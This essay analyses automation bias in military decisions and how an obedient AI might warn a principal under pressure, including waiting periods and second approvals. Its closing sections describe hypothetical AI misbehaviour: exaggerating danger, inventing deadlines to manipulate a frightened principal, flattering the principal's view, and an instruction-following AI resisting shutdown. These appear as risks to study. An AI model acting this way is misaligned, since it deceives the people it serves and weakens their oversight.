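Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the shootdown as a harmful case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a decision aid's advice even when it deserves more trust. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report that Kahn co-wrote at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An article from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation,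 gives the opposite account, in which Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

According to the investigation, the system did neither. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this still required human judgement. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was, and crew members supplied the F-14 label themselves.

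Aegis had accurate data, and some of it suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. The aircraft was climbing steadily, as passenger flights normally do after leaving an airport, and it was inside a civilian air corridor. But Iranian military aircraft also used such corridors and could send civilian codes, so the data did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information.

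The captain therefore followed bad advice from people. He did not usually read the data on his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His air warfare officer accepted the report of a descent without checking the display in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Trust in familiar colleagues is normally useful in a crisis, when nobody has time to check everything, but here it let one man's mistake reach the captain through two others.

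The displays made changes in altitude harder to check than necessary. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the consoles showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. According to Ding, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for showing how fast altitude was changing. Without that, operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper during combat. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into a display that would label aircraft as ascending or descending.

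The Patriot air defence system provides a clearer example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. CSET reports that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator had approved firing on a wrongly identified target.

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the two services taught their crews to use them differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and training relied on rote drills. The Navy trained sailors to do more of the work of identifying aircraft and warned them that the equipment could fail. Neither approach prevented a disaster, and two services with one system each are too few to show that training made the difference.

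### Four or fifteen seconds to attack

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to strike a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds for some decisions and 4 for others. In half of the conditions, an AI made a recommendation after they had looked at the scenario and before they decided.

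In the easy scenarios, either there were enemies and no civilians at risk, or a strike was unjustified because there were no enemies or the danger to civilians was too great. In the morally hard scenarios, a strike could kill enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the hard ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these rates. The published statistics imply that the analysis included only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

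A bigger problem is that the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance on advice. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the hard scenarios and holding fire in the other half, a participant who always obeyed would attack 50% of the time, close to participants' overall rate of 60%. Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed its recommendations or how often those recommendations were right.

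The experiment did find changes in how responsible people felt. After each decision, participants saw its outcome and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

| Average responsibility rating | |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for the AI and p = 0.01 for the time limit). The time limit's effect was clearest in the hard scenarios, where the average fell from 73.8 to 70.3. These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible with an AI advising them.

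Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on automation. But people can also feel less responsible because they had no time to think, and the main effect of the time limit combines trials with and without AI advice. It is also unclear how a weaker sense of responsibility would affect the use of warnings. If someone else would share the blame, an operator might be more willing to follow a recommendation to hold fire and risk missing a target, or more willing to attack.

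### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people changed their minds. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger with some university education. The public sample came from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn had used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it.

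Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice trials, they identified ten more aircraft with part of the picture obscured and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

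The study also varied whether participants read that the AI or analyst had gone through extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was right about half of the time with either description, but participants did not know that.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
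| Switched when the advisor was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with an AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper reports two sets of overall switching rates and does not explain why they differ. The rates are 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public in the summary statistics, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the discussion of the results. In both sets, the cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

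Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public and have better calibrated trust in AI. The claim about automation bias has reasonable support. In a regression limited to easier trials with wrong AI advice, cadets followed the advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) after controlling for age, sex, accuracy in practice, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

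But the cadets also switched less after advice from a human analyst, so their resistance was not specific to AI. They may have been more reluctant to change an answer in general. Their reluctance helped them in this survey, where the advice was no better than chance, but would have lowered their accuracy if the AI had been right 90% of the time.

The public also had more reason to switch. Their accuracy in practice was 52%, hardly better than guessing between two possible answers, and people who are guessing lose nothing by following an advisor, even one who turns out to be wrong. The cadets knew more about the task, so they had more to lose by giving up their first answers.

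The evidence for calibration is that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as extensively tested (p < 0.001), while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. This was a sensible use of the information available, but the cadets were responding to the advisor's reputation. Since the advisors described as tested were no more accurate, the result does not show that cadets could recognise good advice.

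### A doubtful measure of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They infer that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, and that military training does little to change this.

Those percentages are probably far too high. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis apparently did not apply it. The 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easier trials should have included AI advice. The analysis of the cadets covers 516, almost all of them.

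The AI would have been right in about 258 of these trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases in which cadets rejected correct advice, which would be a rejection rate of nearly nine in ten. A simpler explanation is that the count includes cadets who had already given the correct answer and kept it after the AI agreed. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so these cadets would appear to have rejected advice they agreed with.

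This problem affects the comparison for wrong advice less, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if their first answer was right. The cadets probably gave more right answers at first and so had more chances to be misled. If so, the two groups differed more in how easily they were misled than the raw figures suggest.

### From a survey to a crisis

It is uncertain why the cadets did better. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point comparison, although the cadets knew more about AI than the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to overestimate what it can do. The two groups also differed in nationality, sex and year of survey, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show military training was the cause.

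The cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. This caution could help an officer resist a bad recommendation, but it could also make the officer slow to accept a good warning.

The survey lacked the pressures of a real crisis. The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade, and misidentifying an aircraft had no consequences. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, they had no ship to defend and had not announced an intention to fire. They also read the advice directly on a screen, whereas he heard most of his information from colleagues who had already interpreted it. The cadets' answers are weak evidence about senior commanders, who have more experience and usually more people between them and the data.

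### When an AI analyses the intelligence

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two experiments in which American national security experts read about a crisis between states and gave their views on using force. The experts were less likely to favour military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts also considered retaliation more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. This finding concerns blame for an opponent's AI, not trust in one's own, but it suggests that AI could make leaders more cautious at one point in a crisis and more aggressive at another.

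The finding on intelligence may mean that the experts discounted the AI's analysis and so had less reason to act, or that the presence of AI made them more careful about using force in general. In the first case, leaders would give an AI's warning against an attack less weight than a human analyst's, but in the second they might give it at least as much.

An experiment could distinguish between these readings by presenting the same analysis as coming from either an AI or people, and by varying whether it favours or opposes an attack. If the first reading is correct, opposition from the AI would restrain the experts less than opposition from people. Participants would also have to state their intentions before reading the analysis, since the existing finding concerns support for action and not a change of mind.

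### Speed and deference in decisions on war

Armed forces now use AI on a large scale to choose targets. In the war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and prepare strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Kahn and colleagues describe how an American army corps used such a system to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

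A system that produces recommendations faster can create time pressure even if nobody sets a deadline. Checking 13,000 targets for five minutes each would take one person about 1,080 hours. Commanders can hire more reviewers, check fewer targets or spend less time on each. The experiments on deadlines suggest that spending less time on each target could lead reviewers to accept more wrong recommendations.

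AI may also slow decisions down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), drawing on a workshop about a crisis over Taiwan, notes that AI gives leaders more material to check. It also sees a benefit in an assistant that questions leaders' assumptions, argues against their preferred strategy and makes sure they have considered the main alternatives. This could counter groupthink and the tendency to fixate on the first option raised.

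The benefit of AI advice depends on when the assistant gives it. People in a hurry tend to stay close to whatever they saw first, so an assistant that proposes the first option may create the fixation it is supposed to prevent. Advice given after the leaders have chosen a plan avoids this but has to overcome their attachment to it.

These arguments apply best to crises that last days or weeks, as a dispute over Taiwan might. Leaders then have time to ask an AI for its reasons and have analysts check them. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide, and more material would have been more likely to distract him than help him. He would have been better served by a single fact he could verify at a glance, such as the word "ascending" beside the aircraft on his display.

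Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”?* that existing AI systems, and not only some future superintelligence, will influence whether and when states go to war. They see early signs of this in organisations that already rely on AI to support human judgement and sometimes to replace it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that human decisions, aided by algorithms, will remain central to crisis management. The two positions are compatible, because a leader can keep the final decision and still defer to a machine's assessment of the situation.

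Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars who fear that military operators will come to accept a computer's output passively. The Patriot shootdowns show that this can happen. The experiments provide less support for this fear, since the cadets seldom switched to an AI's answer and the national security experts became more reluctant to act on AI analysis. But none of these experiments put people through a developing crisis with an AI advisor, and people who know that a scenario is invented may find it easier to disagree with a machine.

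Some deference may also come from policy. Israel has used a system called Lavender to help generate targets in Gaza, and early reports claimed operators had seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders set a low threshold, an operator can follow the rules exactly and still approve many mistaken targets. Training that operator to be more sceptical would then achieve little unless the rules also let an objection stop a strike.

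The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* observes that the debate about AI in war has focused more on intelligence and targeting than on strategic decisions. The distinction matters for cautionary advice because an AI consulted on strategy might advise leaders not to fight at all, while a targeting system mostly recommends what to strike once they have decided to fight.

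The Belgian drone experiment could provide some evidence on advice of the second kind, at least for single strikes. If its AI sometimes recommended holding fire in the morally hard scenarios, Salatino and colleagues could compare how often participants followed that advice with how often they followed advice to attack. They could also test whether the difference was larger with 4 seconds to decide than with 15.

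## An obedient AI that warns a principal under pressure

A principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI carries out. An AI that carries out every order is only as safe as the orders it receives. It might still prevent a mistake by warning the principal first, but only if the principal then changes or withdraws the order. Principals may give their most dangerous orders in a crisis or a race, when anger, fear and haste can alter how they use advice.

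### Warning first, then obeying

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* starts from the optimistic assumption that developers can build very capable AIs that follow the intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they do and observe. The essay still counts "overly obedient AI" among the remaining dangers, because people who disobeyed have sometimes protected everyone else. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who it says refused to launch a nuclear weapon. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, instead says that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch in 1983. He believed, correctly, that the alarm was false.

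An obedient AI under orders to report every alarm would have reported this one, perhaps adding that it was probably false. The outcome would then have depended on how its superiors, frightened and short of time, weighed that remark.

According to *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, obedience ties the safety of advanced AI to unreliable humans, whose instructions might be "foolish, accidentally catastrophic, or deliberately malicious". The essay suggests that the AI could predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out. By the essay's account, this would not be foolproof, but it should be useful in proportion to how well the AI can predict. Its usefulness also depends on how well the principal uses the prediction.

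*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the human really wants can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The paper suggests that robots might decide for themselves when to obey, while erring on the side of obedience. A robot that warned and then obeyed would gain this advantage only when the human accepted the warning.

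Anthropic's document on the character it wants its Claude models to have describes an AI that always submits to control and correction, "even if it expresses disagreement first". Anthropic calls such an AI dangerous because its good behaviour depends on the people in charge having good aims. It does not want Claude to follow every order, and says Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. In everyday work, though, it wants Claude to warn and then comply. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix the user wants.

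*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example of why it is difficult to let an AI refuse bad orders. A general orders an AI to send autonomous forces to secure the US Capitol, and presents a government legal opinion that this is lawful. The AI thinks the opinion is unsound. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would put the AI's own legal judgement above that of an official body.

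An AI that warns and then obeys avoids overruling anyone, but it would not stop a general who already knows what the order would do. Warnings can help only when the principal is making a mistake. Davidson lists orders that go against people's own goals as a separate hard case, and a warning might help in that case.

### How much weight would stop an order

Suppose a principal is 90% sure that an order is right and will give it if they are more than 70% sure. The AI puts the chance that it is right at 30%, says so, and will still carry out the order if it is given. The two estimates are 60 percentage points apart, so if the principal gives the warning a weight of w, their new estimate is (90 − 60w)%.

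| Weight given to the warning | Principal's new estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (anger) | 79.8% | Gives the order |
| 0.27 (neutral) | 73.8% | Gives the order |
| 0.55 (gratitude) | 57% | Holds back |

The advice weights come from Gino and Schweitzer's first experiment, in which students estimated strangers' body weight. Nobody can check that experiment's data, and the weights are used here only as an illustration, not to predict how a leader would behave.

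The principal has to move from 90% to 70%, which is 20 of the 60 points between their estimate and the AI's, so they must give the AI's estimate a weight of at least one third. A starker warning cannot always make up for a lower weight. With a weight of 0.17, the principal would still be 74.7% sure if the AI put the chance at zero. With a weight of 0.27, a figure of 15% would be just low enough to stop the order, but an AI whose real estimate is 30% would be lying if it gave that figure.

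If principals varied as much as the students in Yaniv's first experiment, a sizeable minority would hold back even though the average principal would not.

The result also depends on how people combine probabilities. Some statisticians prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to probabilities close to 0% or 100%. On that scale, the principal would need to give the warning a weight of about 0.44, but the three weights in the table would lead to the same decisions.

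### What a race adds

A race adds a rival, deadlines that someone else sets, and a disadvantage to waiting. That disadvantage can lead even a calm principal to disregard a warning.

The 70% threshold in the example fits a decision in which a right order gains 3 units compared with holding back and a wrong one loses 7. At 70%, the expected gain (0.7 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.3 × 7). If the principal loses 2 units by holding back because a rival gets ahead, giving the order is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 50%. The principal would then have to give the warning a weight of two thirds, twice as much as before, for it to stop the order, and even the principal whose estimate fell to 57% goes ahead.

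Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this kind of choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they first released in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how cautious to be. Caution makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. Each team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster.

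The risk of disaster also depends on how much teams mind losing. In the model, this is called enmity, which is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Any more would tempt the other team to cut its own caution and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's caution is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80%.

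Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. An AI that gives its principal accurate news about a rival could therefore make the principal less cautious, even if it also warns of the danger.

Everyone in this model is calm and calculates correctly, but people in real contests may not. In 2005 Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan proposed a model of competitive arousal to explain "auction fever", in which rivalry, time pressure, an audience and the wish to be first excite people and make their decisions worse. They tested it with data from auctions of decorated fibreglass cows, a survey of bidders and a laboratory experiment. Some bidders exceeded limits they had set for themselves. Bidders' earlier investment in the auction seemed to matter as well as their excitement.

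Malhotra followed this up in 2010 in *The Desire to Win*. Online bidders' desire to win for its own sake was strongest when they faced rivalry and time pressure together. In a field experiment, he varied the emails telling people they had been outbid. Emails that appealed to the desire to win led to more bidding, but only when both rivalry and time pressure were present.

These studies did not give bidders outside advice, so they do not show how arousal affects the weight people give to advice. The closest thing to a warning was the bidder's own limit, which bidders sometimes exceeded.

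The two explanations call for different remedies. If the principal is calm and accepts the risk because losing looks worse, better information about the danger may not stop them, but an agreement that holds the rival back might. If the principal is excited, time away from the contest might lead them to hold back, even if the rival keeps going.

### What AI developers said about pressure in 2026

Competition among AI companies is a current example of a race, although the evidence about the pressure on them consists of public statements and commentary. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens the risks of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

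In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called this "very substantial" in a race where, he said, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks if its rivals kept working and it made no progress.

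However, Anthropic did not stop all its research. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group's model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay could still matter more to Anthropic's commercial position, which the forecast does not measure.

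Rivals' announcements can add to the pressure. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models one day before Anthropic announced its delay.

Amodei hopes that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that this strategy works better for a company that is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that such a company leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers Anthropic's safety standard far too low to justify this.

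Amodei has a commercial and political interest in how lawmakers and competitors respond to his essays. The essays are good evidence that at least one leading developer describes itself as being in a race and still chose to delay. They do not show how executives weigh a warning about a particular decision from an AI or their own staff.

### Warning before the principal commits

The simplest remedy is to warn earlier. Suppose the principal in the example has only begun to consider the order and is 75% sure of it. A warning of 30% then needs a weight of 0.11 to bring the estimate down to 70%. A weight of 0.17, which was far too low before, would now be enough and would lower the estimate to 67.4%.

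An early warning also comes before the principal has announced the plan or spent anything on it. Some time-pressure experiments suggest that people in a hurry stay close to whatever they saw first, in which case the AI's figure might become the principal's starting point. But hurried people also accept more wrong advice when they see it first, so an early warning makes the principal more dependent on the AI being right.

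As a compromise, the AI could ask the principal for a quick private estimate, then show its warning before the principal tells anyone else or issues the order. The principal would have a view to compare with the AI's, but no public commitment to defend. Nobody appears to have tested this with warnings against a harmful plan.

The AI also has to learn of a plan before it receives the order, or it can't warn early. It could comment on every plan the principal discusses, but then most of its warnings would concern orders the principal would never have given. Anthropic lists excessive warnings among the faults it wants Claude to avoid, because they make Claude more annoying and less useful. A principal who has learned to skip the AI's warnings may also miss an important one.

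### Rules agreed in calm

A principal could decide in advance what effect a warning will have. For example, a government might agree in peacetime that if its AI puts the chance that a strike is justified below 50%, nobody may order the strike until a second official has reviewed the evidence. The leader would then have to wait for the review whether they felt angry or grateful at the time.

The rule has to hold under the pressure it is meant for. The auction bidders who exceeded their own limits had made their rule while calm, but no one else was enforcing it. A rule is more likely to hold if someone else can enforce it.

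An obedient AI may be a poor choice for that role. If it treats the latest instruction as the most important one, the principal can cancel the rule by ordering the AI to ignore it. *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* discusses a similar difficulty with shutdown. An AI whose top priority is its latest task has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. The essay considers giving the AI a ranked list of standing instructions: shut down on command, stay open to future instructions, then carry out the latest task. It says this feels uncomfortably like a "clumsy hack", but that developers might well try it.

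A rule about warnings could go on the same list, above the latest task. The AI would then refuse to carry out an order until the principal completed the agreed review. It would no longer be fully obedient in the moment, but it would still be following the principal's earlier decision. The rule should also specify who can change it and how long a change takes, or a hurried principal will just change it to avoid the review.

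### A second confirmation

Asking the principal "Are you sure?" probably adds little protection. They have just decided and are likely to confirm for the same reasons, especially without more time or new information. Asking a second person offers more protection, because that person has not yet committed to the order.

Requiring a second person's approval stops more mistaken orders if the two people judge independently. Suppose that a principal who has heard a warning still goes ahead with 80% of mistaken orders. If a second person would also approve 80% of them and judges independently, 64% get through. If the second person always follows the first, 80% still do. People in the same room who face the same threat and hear the same reports are unlikely to judge independently. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* similarly says that humans who supervise AI in high-stakes settings must not become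 "rubber stamps".

The second person should therefore see the AI's warning and the evidence directly, and answer before learning what the principal wants. The captain of the Vincennes had no such check on the report that the aircraft was descending.

Nuclear states already use safeguards of this kind. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, divides their safeguards into three groups. The first makes sure an order is genuine, the second limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and the third checks whether the order is sound, for example by requiring more than one party to commit the force. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control. They often resist the third because it constrains them, and introducing it usually requires their agreement.

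A requirement for a second signature may therefore be easier to adopt in a calm period. A leader who expects to be in charge during the next crisis may not want the requirement, but might accept it if it also binds successors and rivals. Once a crisis has begun, there may be nobody with the authority to impose it.

### Waiting periods

A compulsory wait would give the principal time to read the AI's reasons, have someone check them and consider alternatives. It might also let strong feelings fade, though how long that takes is uncertain. A pause of a few minutes might be too short, because some effects of cortisol are delayed. None of the experiments on emotion and advice tested whether people use advice normally again after a wait.

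In his November essay, Amodei proposes a wait to stop AI from building ever better successors faster than people can follow, though he did not design it to correct hurried judgement. As Lifland quotes it, a leading AI model with significantly greater capabilities would not be allowed to help improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. No warning triggers the wait, and it would apply however calm or hurried a company's leaders were.

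Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies, whose investors want new models quickly. Amodei says that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

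Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts of how fast AI will develop, and they don't measure whether executives would decide more wisely.

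Two features of the proposal would still suit a wait designed for hurried decisions. Someone sets the length of the wait before the decision arises, and a law would bind competitors too. In the race example, the threshold for giving the order fell to 50% because holding back let a rival get ahead. If the rival also has to wait, that disadvantage shrinks, and if it disappears, the threshold returns to 70%.

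A domestic law would not remove the disadvantage of waiting if the main rival is abroad. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A military leader faces the same problem, because an agreement to pause before acting on an AI's analysis protects both sides only if each can tell that the other is keeping to it.

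### When waiting does harm

Even without a race, waiting may be a mistake, as in a medical emergency or a missile attack. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes, so a rule requiring him to wait ten would in effect have forbidden him to fire. Davidson lists a slow chain of command among the hard cases for AI design, along with compromised and unclear authority.

The example can show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that waiting would reveal for certain whether the order is right, and that the principal could still give it afterwards. Waiting would then avoid the loss of 7 units if the order is wrong. A principal who is 90% sure the order is right expects this to save 0.7 units on average (0.1 × 7) and will accept a delay only if it loses less than that. The AI estimates a 30% chance that the order is right, which raises the expected saving to 4.9 units (0.7 × 7), so any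 delay that loses less than 4.9 units would be better than acting immediately.

The principal and the AI therefore disagree about the value of waiting as well as about the order. The more confident the principal is, the more pointless the wait will seem, even if that confidence is misplaced. This is the strongest reason to set the length of a wait beforehand. It is also a reason to set different lengths for different decisions, with no wait where a delay of minutes could lead to deaths and a second person can still confirm the order.

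### When the warning is wrong

All of these remedies help a mistaken warning as much as a correct one. In the example, a principal who gives the warning a weight of 0.55 cancels the order, which seemed wise when the AI was right. But if the order really does have a 90% chance of being right, cancelling it loses an average of 2 units (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7).

If anxious people rely more on advice and are worse at telling good advice from bad, a frightened leader may be more likely to heed a mistaken warning and give up a sound plan. Making such a leader more receptive to warnings in general would be a poor remedy. The leader would do better to check how often the AI's past warnings were right, ideally on similar decisions and before any crisis begins.

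Such a record may be hard to compile for rare decisions. If a leader heeds a warning and cancels a strike, people may never learn whether the strike would have been a disaster. The AI could build a record on exercises and smaller decisions, but success there would not guarantee good judgement about a war.

The warning could also be manipulative. An AI with its own aims, or an attacker who had altered the AI's information, could exploit a frightened principal by exaggerating the danger or inventing a deadline. Even a well-meaning AI might learn to exaggerate if its developers rewarded it for preventing bad orders, because an estimate of 15% would stop the principal in the example who gives advice a weight of 0.27, while an honest 30% would not. Developers would have to reward accurate estimates instead, whatever the principal then did.

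An AI could fail in the opposite way by telling the principal what they want to hear. If it puts the chance at 85% because the principal clearly favours the order, its advice offers no protection, however heavily the principal weighs it.

A principal can also order an obedient AI to stop giving warnings. Someone who is angry or short of time may be especially tempted to do so, and if the AI obeys, it will not object to the next order. Preventing this would require making the duty to warn a standing instruction that the principal cannot cancel during a crisis.
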